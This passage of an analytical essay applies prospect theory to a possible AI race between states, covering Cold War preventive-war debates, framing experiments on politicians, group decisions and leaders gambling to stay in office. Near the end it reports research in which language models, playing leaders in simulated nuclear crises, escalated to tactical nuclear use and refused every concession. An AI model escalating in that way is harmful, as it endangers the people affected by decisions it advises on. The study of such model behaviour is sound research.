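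The fear did make Eisenhower accept one risk he had been avoiding. He had stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, partly because Moscow protested and partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement. He allowed the flights again under pressure to find out how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, and a summit meeting in Paris collapsed two weeks later.

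### Why the United States rejected preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it became stronger. The idea spread in Washington soon after 1945, according to the historian Gian Gentile, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. The idea became more urgent after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. In this case the loss was real, since the United States no longer had the only atomic bombs.

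The National Security Council's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (April 1950), better known as NSC 68, considered war as one of four possible courses. It recommended rapid rearmament and rejected war because an atomic attack would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender, Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. That August, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. A few days later, President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

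Eisenhower took the argument for preventive war seriously before he rejected it. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, he wrote privately that an unending arms race might force the country to consider starting a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union could build a large thermonuclear arsenal. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would violate the principles on which the country was founded. Eisenhower also opposed the proposal, and the security policy he approved in January 1955 ruled out preventive war.

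His government did not return to preventive war when it feared a missile gap. A National Security Council policy paper written after Sputnik described it as "not an acceptable course either to the United States or its major allies" and called for arms control with safeguards and more use of non-military measures. American leaders therefore refused to attack both when the decline was real and when it was imaginary, which counts against the idea that a feeling of loss leads directly to war.

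Prospect theory can accommodate this restraint. Rearmament gave Truman and Eisenhower another way to avoid the loss, so they did not have to choose between certain decline and a gamble. Eisenhower also doubted that winning would be worth much. He asked in 1954 what the United States would do with a victory that left everything from central Germany to the Pacific in ruins and without a government. In the earlier calculations, a successful attack returned the declining state to 0. If success would still leave it at −30, then using the 1992 values, the highest chance of failure its leaders would accept falls from 76 percent to 49 percent. If victory would leave the state as badly off as the decline would, they would not attack at any odds.

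## Experiments on politicians and officials

Historians can study Truman and Eisenhower only through records, but researchers have given legislators or local politicians in at least eight countries the same problems that psychologists give to students. Most of these experiments use a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981.

### The "Asian disease" problem

Participants imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual Asian disease, which experts expect to kill 600 people. They must choose between two programmes to fight it. Half of the participants read this version:

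- One programme will save 200 people.
- The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

The other half read this one:

- Under one programme, 400 people will die.
- Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

Both versions describe the same two programmes. Yet 72 percent of students who read the first version chose the certain result, while 78 percent of those who read the second chose the gamble. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. In the 1979 experiment with Israeli pounds, by contrast, the outcomes themselves changed from winning money to losing it.

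Prospect theory explains the result by a difference in reference points. People who read about lives saved tend to compare the outcomes with a disaster in which all 600 die, while people who read about deaths compare them with a country without the disease. With the 1992 values for curvature and probability weights, the gamble is about 88 percent as good as saving 200 people for certain, but only about 80 percent as bad as 400 certain deaths. The theory therefore predicts that most people in the first group will choose the certain option and most in the second will choose the gamble.

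An adviser could describe the declining state's choice in the same two ways. Suppose an attack has a 40 percent chance of success. The adviser could tell the president that the country will certainly lose 60 points of its position unless it attacks, which carries a 60 percent chance of losing all 100. Or he could say that the country can keep 40 points for certain, or attack for a 40 percent chance of keeping all 100. With the 1992 values, a president would attack if he accepted the first description but not if he accepted the second.

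### What legislators chose

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave a version of the disease problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. They concluded that politicians are at least as prone to framing effects as the people who elect them. The table compares their results with those of the students in the original experiment and a later group of legislators.

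| Who chose | Took the gamble when reading about lives saved | Took the gamble when reading about deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 28% | 78% | 50 points |
| Citizens of Belgium, Canada and Israel | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| Legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| Legislators in Britain, Canada and South Africa | 12% | 58% | 46 points |

The wording changed the legislators' choices about as much as it changed the citizens'. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* show large effects among Belgian legislators (from 41 to 83 percent) and Canadian ones (from 34 to 79). The change among Israeli legislators was smaller, from 53 to 69 percent, and could easily be due to chance because the sample included just 29 of them.

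Averaged over both versions, 63 percent of the legislators gambled, compared with 54 percent of the citizens. Other research suggests that politicians like risk more than most people do. Heß, von Scheve and colleagues (2013), in *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population*, surveyed the Bundestag in late 2011 and found that its members were even more risk-loving than the self-employed. Thomas, Heß and Wagner (2017), in *Reluctant to Reform?*, added 106 ministry officials and described them as risk-loving too. A general taste for risk would make leaders more willing to gamble whether their states were rising or declining.

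The last row of the table comes from Weinberg's (2023) survey of 128 legislators in the winter of 2020–21, reported in *Feelings of Trust, Distrust and Risky Decision-Making in Political Office*. The legislators had governed through the COVID-19 pandemic for ten or eleven months, which may be why so few of them would gamble with lives they could save for certain. One Canadian wrote, "I don't like to gamble with people's lives."

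Weinberg also gave the legislators two problems from ordinary politics. In one, they had to decide whether to speak for a new protest movement on television, when doing so was equally likely to help or hurt their party in the polls. In the other, they could defy their party and vote for an economic package that was equally likely to improve or worsen unemployment and the budget deficit. He told some legislators that the current situation was better than expected and others that it was worse. Those told it was worse took the risk only slightly more often, by 55 to 47 percent in the first problem and 38 to 33 percent in the second, and both differences could be due to chance.

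The vote on the package probably reflects party discipline more than attitudes to risk. A British member explained that "it is a whipped vote!", meaning that the party had told its members how to vote. Weinberg groups an executive decision to go to war with the disease problem, because in both cases the results could be catastrophic for other people and the politician could not escape responsibility. By that reasoning, a president deciding on a strike would resemble the legislators whose choices changed with the wording more than those who followed their party.

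### Continuing with a failing programme

Sheffer and his co-authors also asked 382 legislators and 4,415 citizens about a government loan programme. Five years earlier the government had invested $500 million in it, expecting to get everything back, but had recovered only $300 million or $450 million. The department running the programme now wanted another $100 million, and forecast that one more year would recover both the new money and the rest of the original investment. Eighty-four percent of the legislators voted to continue, compared with 71 percent of the citizens.

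Sheffer and his co-authors interpret this as evidence that politicians are more prone than citizens to keep funding a failing project. The result would matter for a government that had already spent heavily on an AI race. But voting yes was reasonable for anyone who believed the forecast, since $100 million would bring back $150 million or $300 million. Legislators may simply trust such forecasts more than citizens do. If past losses had driven the votes, more legislators should have continued after losing $200 million than after losing $50 million. Slightly fewer did (81 percent against 86), although the difference was not statistically significant.

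They also found that politicians favour a policy more than citizens do when it is presented as the status quo. This would usually work against an attack, since attacking a rival departs from existing policy. It could favour continuing a covert sabotage programme that was already running when a new leader took office.

### Answering to voters

Politicians, unlike students in a laboratory, have to defend their choices in public. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians across the United States, who also responded to the wording. When reminded that the decision was public and could affect the next election, the politicians took more risks, but only if they intended to run again.

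The earlier study in three countries also varied accountability and found no clear effect. Among legislators reminded of their accountability, 54 percent gambled, compared with 60 percent of the rest. The reminded legislators gambled less in Belgium (45 percent against 65) and more in Canada (68 against 52), though neither difference was conclusive. The American result therefore needs repeating before anyone applies it to presidents, who also differ from mayors and city councillors in that they command armed forces.

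Politicians may also measure losses differently from how analysts assume. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, by Jona Linde and Barbara Vis, reports that votes seemed to shape the reference point of Dutch members of parliament more than policy did. A leader's sense of gain or loss might then depend more on poll numbers than on whether the country was ahead or behind in AI. The finding is tentative because it rests on 46 members, who according to Weinberg showed a significant effect in the disease problem but not in the problems about votes.

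### Closer to expected utility than students

Several researchers have found that politicians make more consistent choices than students, but not fully consistent ones. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007) tested 32 Spanish politicians on political and public questions and concluded that framing effects "do not disappear with expertise". In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that the politicians were less cautious than students about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses, so their choices were closer to expected utility theory.

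Dutch studies found similar results. Vis and Stolwijk's *In "A League of Their Own?"* (2022) compared 211 local politicians with 260 students. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the share who gambled by 33 percentage points among the students but only 17 among the politicians. Linde and Vis found that members of parliament also distorted probabilities less than students did.

If heads of government resemble the Dutch legislators, the highest chance of failure at which the declining state would attack should be between 64 and 76 percent. The lower limit assumes curvature alone, and the upper limit adds the students' probability weights.

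Researchers disagree about politicians partly because they compare them with different groups. Sheffer and his co-authors used representative samples of citizens and found politicians no better. The Spanish and Dutch researchers used students and found politicians somewhat better. In the disease problem, the students in the 1981 study responded more strongly to the wording than the citizens did, so politicians can seem less affected by wording when compared with students than when compared with citizens.

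Practice may not explain politicians' steadiness, because Vis and Stolwijk also found a task at which politicians did worse than students. Asked to set a budget for dealing with people who cause a public nuisance, students gave more for 53 troublemakers than for 23. Politicians did not, although they agreed when asked that the budgets should differ. Councillors set budgets routinely, and Vis and Stolwijk suspect that the councillors answered quickly from habit while the students had to think.

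### A wider comparison of elites and the public

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered 162 comparisons from 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary people or students. The elites included politicians, civil servants and military officers. After allowing for the number of tests, he found that the two groups differed significantly in their responses in only 12 percent of the comparisons.

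Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reached a similar figure but doubted what it means. They set aside 23 comparisons that did not test a real political treatment. In only 28 of the remaining 139 did the experiment measurably change the public's answers. If neither elites nor the public respond to an experiment, they will look alike even if their psychology differs. In the 28 comparisons where the public did respond, the elites' response differed from the public's 43 percent of the time.

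Framing supports Kertzer's argument better than most treatments do, because researchers already know that it affects people. After merging similar treatments, Guntermann and Lenz found a gap between elites and the public in five of the 24 that concerned well-established psychological biases, compared with 27 of the other 66. These counts do not correct for the number of tests, but they suggest that ordinary people's reactions are a better guide to how politicians react to gains and losses than to how politicians react to, say, partisan messages.

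### Crises and people who work on them

Experiments seldom involve the people who would advise on a strike. Renshon's study of status included 77 senior officials and officers, but it tested whether participants would persist in a losing war, not how they choose between a certain loss and a gamble. In 2006 Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz compared military officers with students, and Vis and Stolwijk list that study among those that found mostly differences between elites and others. None of the experiments on politicians described here included Chinese officials, whose careers depend on the party rather than voters.

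Recent work on other professions gives little reason to expect that training removes the effect. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, found that certified public accountants who were good with numbers and inclined to think before answering still departed from rational choice as others do. Leaders also differ from most participants because they choose on behalf of others. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, asked professionals to make choices of this type for themselves and for other people and found almost no difference.

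Experiments on the public have used scenarios closer to war. Berejikian and Zwald recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and presented them with crises in which their country was trying to protect an ally from attack. Participants could support continued deterrence or escalation. Rewording the possible results of the military options changed both how much risk participants would accept and how willing they were to escalate.

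Theories of deterrence often assume that the public's tolerance for risk stays fixed throughout a crisis. If it shifts with how the options are worded, a leader who presents a rival's AI programme as a loss could create some of the pressure to act that he later cites as a constraint. But participants in the experiment read only the researchers' description, while in a real crisis opposition politicians and journalists would describe the same options differently.

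### How far the answers carry over

The 600 deaths that legislators risked by choosing the gamble were hypothetical. Defenders of the experiments reply that the framing effect also appears when something is at stake. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, point to Monika Bütler and Michel Maréchal, who found framing effects in a Swiss referendum. That is good evidence that framing can influence real political decisions, but one voter among millions risks very little by choosing badly. A president would have more reason to think hard and more people to help.

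Careful thought may not prevent framing effects. Kuehnhanss and his co-authors also cite Deborah Frisch, who found the effect among people who agreed, on reflection, that the two versions of a problem deserved the same answer. In their own experiment, framing swayed professionals with the education and experience that governments look for in officials about as easily as it swayed students.

The subject of the decision matters more. When Kuehnhanss and his co-authors replaced the disease with questions of economic policy, most people still chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as gains. When the outcomes were described as losses, people split about evenly in two of the three problems and leaned slightly towards the gamble in the third. A government that sees a rival's lead in AI as a matter of market share may therefore respond less strongly than one that sees it as a matter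 of survival.

Participants in the disease problem are also told the odds, which leaders in a real crisis are not. DeKay and Garge (2023), in *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect*, found that the effect is largest when the stated probability is middling and smaller when it is low or high. Wording should then matter most to a leader who thinks a strike is about as likely to succeed as to fail, and less to one who is nearly sure of the result.

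Many of the samples are small and self-selected. Weinberg invited every member of three parliaments, and between 6 and 15 percent completed his survey properly. Sheffer and his co-authors found that 97 percent of the people they interviewed finished the disease problem, but their Canadian sample leaned towards the opposition. The Conservatives, who governed Canada at the time, held 54 percent of the seats but supplied only 14 of the 43 participants. Few studies allow separate conclusions about ministers. Three-quarters of Weinberg's British participants had at some time sat on the front bench, as ministers or opposition spokespeople, so at least some had experience of being responsible for a department.

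A more basic objection is that the wording of the disease problem could explain people's choices without a value function. The certain option in the first version says that 200 people will be saved and leaves out the 400 who will not. In the second version, it gives only the deaths. The gamble mentions both a good and a bad result in each version. A reader of the first version may prefer saving some people to possibly saving nobody, and a reader of the second may prefer a chance of no deaths to some deaths for certain.

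DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this explanation with 81 variants of the problem, using 906 people online and 521 students. The framing effect could grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions included good news, bad news or both, so mismatched wording was part of the cause. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the test with 1,697 people who resembled the American population. The 477 who chose between options that stated both what would be saved and what would be lost still responded to the frame.

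Researchers have not yet tested these fully worded versions on politicians, so the 39-point shift among legislators probably overstates how much wording would sway them in a complete briefing. A briefing that tells ministers both what the country would keep and what it would lose should reduce the influence of wording. However, a minister who already believes the country is entitled to its old position could still see everything in the briefing as a loss.

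## From individual minds to state decisions

A minister who thinks the country is entitled to its old lead still has to persuade colleagues before the state acts. Levy objected in 1997 that psychologists had developed prospect theory for individuals and tested it on them, so scholars could not assume it described collective decisions. A cabinet may outvote its most frightened member, ministries bargain over what to propose, and officials may carry out something milder than the leader wanted.

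Individual biases can cancel out, persist or grow when a group makes state policy. Norbert Kerr and two colleagues concluded in a 1996 review of laboratory research that no simple rule predicts which will happen. The outcome depends on the size of the group, the strength of its members' bias and, above all, how the group reaches its decision.

The disease problem shows why the decision rule matters. The table gives the chance that a committee would gamble if its members resembled the legislators surveyed in Belgium, Canada and Israel, all read the same wording, and voted without discussion.

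| Whose agreement the gamble needs | After reading about lives saved | After reading about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One legislator | 41% | 80% |
| Three out of five | 33% | 94% |
| All three members of a committee | 7% | 51% |

Majority voting strengthens a leaning that most members share, so the wording affects the committee of five more than it affects one legislator. If everyone has to agree, the committee gambles less often, but the wording still has a large effect.

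Biases are more likely to cancel out when members start from different reference points. With the 1992 values, a minister who still measures from the old position would accept up to a 76 percent chance of failure before rejecting an attack, while one who has accepted the decline would accept only up to 31 percent. A cabinet with two ministers of the first kind and three of the second would vote down an attack with a 50 percent chance of failure. Ministers who shared an intelligence estimate, or had all been taught a history of national humiliation, would be less likely to disagree in this way.

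### What groups do in experiments

The most direct test comes from *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022), which used three large experiments to examine what happens to biases that favour hawks when people decide together. The biases were risk-seeking in the face of losses; reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it; and the intentionality bias, a readiness to assume that others meant the harm they caused. The experiments compared individuals with hierarchical groups, in which one member has the final say, and horizontal groups, in which members decide as equals.

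Groups were as susceptible to these biases as individuals, and neither structure significantly reduced them. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

These results weaken Levy's objection, because they suggest that discussion does not remove a bias. But the participants were not officials. They had no ministries to defend, no staff to check the odds, and no need to work together for years afterwards. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a conversation among a few advisers than about a government.

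Kertzer applied the findings to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022). He thought Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than Putin expected, and that group deliberation was unlikely to restrain him. Carly Wayne, a co-author, said the work challenges the idea that groups are a cure-all.

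Groups may do worse than individuals when they have already invested in a policy. In a 1993 experiment, Glen Whyte found that groups were more likely than individuals to put more resources into a failing course of action, and that they committed larger amounts. Prospect theory offers an explanation, because people who compare outcomes with what they had before spending the money see stopping as a certain loss and continuing as a chance to recover it. *Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations* (1998) reports that past spending influenced both individuals and groups, and that group majorities that made this error had more influence than minorities that reasoned better. One sceptical minister might therefore have little effect on a cabinet that had already spent heavily on an AI race.

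### Polarisation and groupthink

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that groups chose riskier options than their members had favoured beforehand. Later experiments also found shifts towards caution. Psychologists call the general pattern group polarisation, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Members mostly hear new arguments for the side they favour, and some want to appear at least as committed as their colleagues.

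Whyte argued in 1989 that group polarisation could combine with prospect theory to produce disastrous decisions. If every option looks like a loss, most members favour the riskier one before the meeting, and discussion pushes them further towards it. By the same reasoning, discussion would make a government that thinks its position is secure more cautious. This would widen the difference in risk-taking between states that feel they are losing and states that do not. However, the groups that Kertzer and his co-authors studied were about as biased as individuals.

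Groupthink is a different process, in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. The psychologist Irving Janis described it in 1972, using President Kennedy's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion as a main example. Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger opposed the plan in private memos and later blamed himself for saying so little in the meetings.

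Polarisation can happen in a frank discussion, whereas groupthink requires people to keep their doubts to themselves. Janis advised leaders not to announce their own preference early and to ask someone to argue against the plan. These steps could expose a bad estimate of a strike's chances of success. They would do less to change a reference point that everyone shared, since the person arguing against the strike might also regard the old lead as rightfully the country's.

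Janis built his theory of groupthink largely from known failures, so it is easy to apply after a disaster but hard to use for prediction. Secrecy would probably make groupthink more likely in a decision to sabotage a rival's data centres, because few people could know about the plan, and those who did might be the ones who had worked on it.

### Who writes the briefing

Officials usually draft the options that leaders choose from, and the list they present can change the decision even if every number on it is correct. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that the classic briefing would offer nuclear war, present policy or surrender, so that the president would choose the middle one.

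Omitting an option can change the declining state's decision. Its leaders would attack at up to a 76 percent chance of failure if the only alternative were a certain fall to −60. If officials also presented a plan to build more computing power and protect it better, which would limit the fall to −40, the leaders would accept at most about a 49 percent chance of failure. An agency that wanted a strike would not need to exaggerate the chances of success if it could keep this plan out of the briefing.

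Officials also choose the baseline, such as the average lead over China or the widest recent one. They can forecast what a rival could build or what it probably will build, a choice that was disputed in the missile gap debate. Agencies that would receive the money for catching up have an interest in the more alarming estimate, as the US Air Force did in the 1950s. AI companies may have a similar interest, because a government that believes it is falling behind is more likely to give them contracts or relax their rules. They also know more than the government about their unreleased models.

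Political scientists disagree about whether advisers' recommendations follow from the agencies they work for or depend more on beliefs about force they held before taking the job. If agencies matter more, a president can get competing frames by consulting rival ones. The Army and Navy, for example, gave lower missile estimates than the Air Force. But a president who appoints like-minded people to every agency will hear much the same frame from all of them if their prior beliefs matter more.

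### Concentrated power and veto points

In a state where one person decides, that person's reference point matters more, and nobody else's can cancel it out. Xi Jinping leads the Chinese Communist Party and chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, so his view of whether second place is a loss probably matters more than any one American's view of first place. A single ruler may also find it easier to retreat, because fewer people can block a concession. Fear of losing office can make a leader either more or less willing to concede.

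Jessica Weeks, in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), found that dictators started more military disputes when they faced no strong civilian elite. Regimes whose civilian elites could punish the leader were about as cautious as democracies. This supports the idea that veto points restrain the use of force, but it does not test prospect theory, because unconstrained dictators might be more aggressive even when they feel secure.

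Veto points restrain only the actions that need approval. An American president needs Congress to fund a large programme of data centres, and two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty limiting AI. Presidents have often ordered limited strikes without a vote in Congress, and a covert cyberattack would involve even fewer people. A divided Congress could block the safer ways of avoiding a loss while leaving the president free to gamble on an attack. It could also keep a failing policy going, because ending a crash programme created by law would take another law.

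### AI systems as advisers

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring the use of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in crisis decisions. These models could add a bias that is harder to cancel out. If the foreign ministry, the armed forces and the president's staff all consulted the same model, their advice would lean the same way.

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether language models show the pattern that prospect theory describes. He collected 2,550 decisions from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning). In each story, the model could take half a point for certain, an even chance of one point, or a one in four chance of two points. All three options had the same expected value. One version of each story described a threatened loss and the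 other an opportunity to gain. The table shows how often the models, taken together, chose either risky option.

| Story | Facing a loss | Facing a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 92% | 11% |
| Maritime crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Border dispute, in English | 75% | 32% |
| Border dispute, in French | 75% | 60% |
| Business merger | 34% | 38% |
| Trade route | 12% | 18% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |

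In Payne's results, the models took more risks to avoid losses in the maritime and border crises, but the largest effect came from the championship game, and the career story produced a strong effect in the opposite direction. These results support a narrower claim than his abstract, which describes framing effects as far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. When the models took a risk in the military stories, they nearly always chose the middle option, which was to match the opponent's move. They chose all-out escalation once in 720 decisions in English. In the border dispute, they chose it 12 times in French and never in English, so the language of a briefing might matter too.

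The two versions of each story also differ in more than wording. In the championship game, the team is either tied or 15 points behind with two minutes left. Half a point is worthless to a team that far behind, so even an unbiased coach might gamble. In the border dispute, the opponent either holds land that "rightfully" belongs to the model's country or has given that country an excuse to expand. The experiment therefore tests how models react to different situations more than how they react to different descriptions of the same one.

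When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, the framing effect disappeared. GPT-4o and o3 almost always gave indifference as their answer, and when he required a choice, they picked the certain option. But in the answers he prints, o3 treated the value function as a straight line, so framing could not affect the result.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) have since tested newer models on different problems. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, they gave 20 models and 360 people choices between sums of money. Reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem before answering, were largely insensitive to how the choices were framed. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much as someone maximizing expected value would. Conversational models were highly sensitive to framing, considerably more so than people. Comparisons between related models suggested that training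 in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

Payne had found no such division, possibly because he posed a different kind of problem. Reasoning models can choose between sums of money by calculation, but his options all had the same expected value, so calculation could not show which was better. In the border dispute, o3 took more risks under threat of loss, even though it usually did the calculations in the military stories. Calculation can't settle many strategic decisions either, because people disagree about which values to use.

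More information reduces the effect of gain-loss framing in some language models but not in others. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) collected 11,519 choices about dangers such as a disease outbreak and a wildfire from models answering without extended reasoning. Without further information, the six models chose the safe option between 27 and 79 percentage points less often when the text described losses than when it described gains. When the models could read four cards about the options, the gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so GPT-4.1's smaller gap does not prove that information in general removes the effect.

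Models also seem to be less loss-averse than most people. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports estimates of lambda between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with about 2 in studies of people. This would not matter for a declining state that sees only losses ahead, because lambda cancels out when comparing losses with losses. It could matter for a secure state, because loss aversion makes such a state much less willing to gamble, and a model adviser with a lambda near 1 would not provide that restraint.

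The closest test to an AI rivalry is a set of simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival superpowers in 21 games. Claude, playing a power in decline, explained one escalation by writing, "I cannot afford to appear weak". GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

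GPT-5.2's change fits the certainty effect, since a deadline turns a likely defeat into a certain one. It also fits ordinary calculation, because a player who is about to lose the whole game has little left to protect. The games with and without deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not have been the only cause. The models were acting as leaders, whereas an adviser's influence depends on whether anyone follows the advice.

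Officials can test an AI adviser more thoroughly than a human one. Before a crisis, they could give it the same strike plan hundreds of times, sometimes describing what the country would keep and sometimes what it would lose, and count how often the recommendation changed. They would have to repeat the test for each new model, and newer models have already replaced GPT-5.2 and the others in these studies.

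## Leaders who gamble to save themselves

A president who gets honest advice about a strike can still order it against the country's interest because he wants to stay in office. In one version of this, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection, a leader who would probably lose office by accepting a defeat takes a risk that is bad for the country but improves his chance of staying. He can do this without any psychological bias, even if he knows the exact odds.

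### When a bad gamble suits the leader

Suppose the leader of the declining state has a 5 percent chance of staying in office if he lets the rival pull ahead in AI. An attack on the rival's programme has a 20 percent chance of success. He would keep his job if it succeeded and lose it if it failed, so attacking raises his chance of staying in office to 20 percent. But the attack is worse for the country on average, with an expected result of −80, compared with −60 if it accepts the decline.

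A leader who cares only about staying in office will gamble whenever that gives him a better chance of survival than accepting the loss. This leader would attack even if the chance of failure were just under 95 percent. With the 1992 values, a leader who cared only about the country would attack only if the chance of failure were below about 76 percent, so he would refuse this attack.

The leader can lose only his job, and the further 40 points of damage from a failed attack fall on everyone else. That changes if he could also face exile, prison or death for failing. In the table, staying in office is worth 100, an ordinary retirement 0 and prison −100.

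| What the leader expects if he loses office | Accepting decline | Attacking | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement in either case | 5 | 20 | Attack |
| Retirement after decline, prison after a failed attack | 5 | −60 | Accept decline |
| Prison in either case | −90 | −60 | Attack |

In the middle row he would attack only if the chance of success were above about 52 percent. Harsh punishment deters him there because he can avoid it by accepting the decline. When he faces prison whether he accepts the decline or attacks and fails, harsh punishment makes the gamble more attractive, because attacking then improves his prospects by 30 points instead of 15. A leader who cared about the country and counted its extra expected loss of 20 points in full would refuse to attack when he expected retirement but would still attack when he expected prison.

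### Why voters judge by results

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, used a mathematical model to explain how voters create this incentive. A leader usually knows much more than the public about a foreign conflict. Voters cannot tell whether an intervention was wise when he ordered it, so they judge him by how it turned out. The threat of dismissal after a defeat discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue a war that well-informed voters would end.

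Voters who judge by results also sometimes dismiss a capable leader who made the best available decision but was unlucky. Downs and Rocke see no way for voters to avoid this while they know so little. In a contest over AI, voters would probably know much less than their leaders, because much of the evidence about a rival's unreleased models would be secret.

Secrecy could make the temptation worse. If a covert cyberattack failed and nobody found out, the leader would still have his 5 percent chance of staying in office. A leader who cared only about office would therefore find the attack worth trying, however unlikely it was to succeed. The rival could discover the attack and retaliate, but the leader might think discovery unlikely.

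Sarah Croco's *Peace at What Price?* examines why the public holds some leaders accountable for a war and not others. Prorok studied civil wars between 1980 and 2010 and found that leaders who were responsible for a war were more likely to be punished after fighting it badly, and less likely to end it or make concessions. By the same logic, a president who had launched a crash programme or a sabotage campaign would find it harder to stop than a successor from the other party would.

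### What happens to leaders who lose

In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) extended the argument from losing office to what happens to leaders afterwards. He compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which combine features of both. He distinguished leaders who stayed in power after a defeat, those who lost power, and those who also suffered exile, imprisonment or death. Only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and suffer further punishment whether their defeat was moderate or disastrous, so they had little reason to settle for a moderate loss. Wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

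About 8 percent of leaders who left office in a regular manner, such as after an election, suffered exile, jail or death afterward, compared with 80 percent of those who left irregularly, as in a coup.

In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans present a formal model in which leaders are more willing to make concessions when the outcome of a dispute has little effect on their hold on office, and when losing office would do them little harm. The model correctly predicted which types of nondemocratic regime were more often involved in war. It also suggests that a rival could make a concession more likely by helping the other leader stay in office after making it, perhaps by offering terms he could present at home as a success.

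### Risk-taking that looks like prospect theory

A leader's need for supporters can produce almost the same pattern of choices as the value function. In the model of Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, a leader stays in office if at least half of his supporters back him, and each is more likely to do so the better the country fares in a dispute. Suppose he has 200 supporters, and each one's chance of backing him equals the share of the disputed prize that he wins. Their formula then gives these results:

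| Outcome | Leader's chance of staying in office |
|---|---|
| 40 percent of the prize for certain | 8% |
| An even chance of 20 or 60 percent | 46% |
| 60 percent of the prize for certain | 92% |
| An even chance of 40 or 80 percent | 54% |

Each gamble has the same average as the certain outcome above it. The leader should gamble if he is heading for 40 percent and avoid risk if he is heading for 60. His choices match the reflection effect even though he calculates correctly and cares only about holding office. Evidence that leaders take risks when losing therefore cannot, by itself, show that prospect theory is right.

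Goemans and Fey apply their model to Germany's decision in early 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning. German leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, but according to Goemans and Fey they were desperate for a "sufficient peace", one good enough to keep their support at home. The British knew how dangerous the submarines were but would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. The United States declared war in April 1917, and by the end of 1918 Germany had lost and Kaiser Wilhelm II was in exile.

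This is a strong example because Germany's leaders expected the main danger and accepted it, but it is weaker evidence about their motives. They also believed that the submarines might starve Britain into peace before American troops arrived, so a government with no fear for its own survival might have made the same choice. *War and Punishment* (Goemans 2000) examines more closely how domestic politics and their own postwar fates affected the way governments in the First World War judged the cost of fighting.

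### Do insecure leaders start more conflicts?

If leaders commonly gambled for resurrection, those most likely to lose office should start more conflicts. Chiozza and Goemans tested this in *Peace through Insecurity* with data on 1,364 leaders between 1919 and 1992. To separate this effect from the insecurity that a crisis may itself cause, they first estimated each leader's risk of losing office from factors such as age and how long leaders in that country usually lasted. They then examined whether the estimated risk predicted who started an international crisis by threatening or using force.

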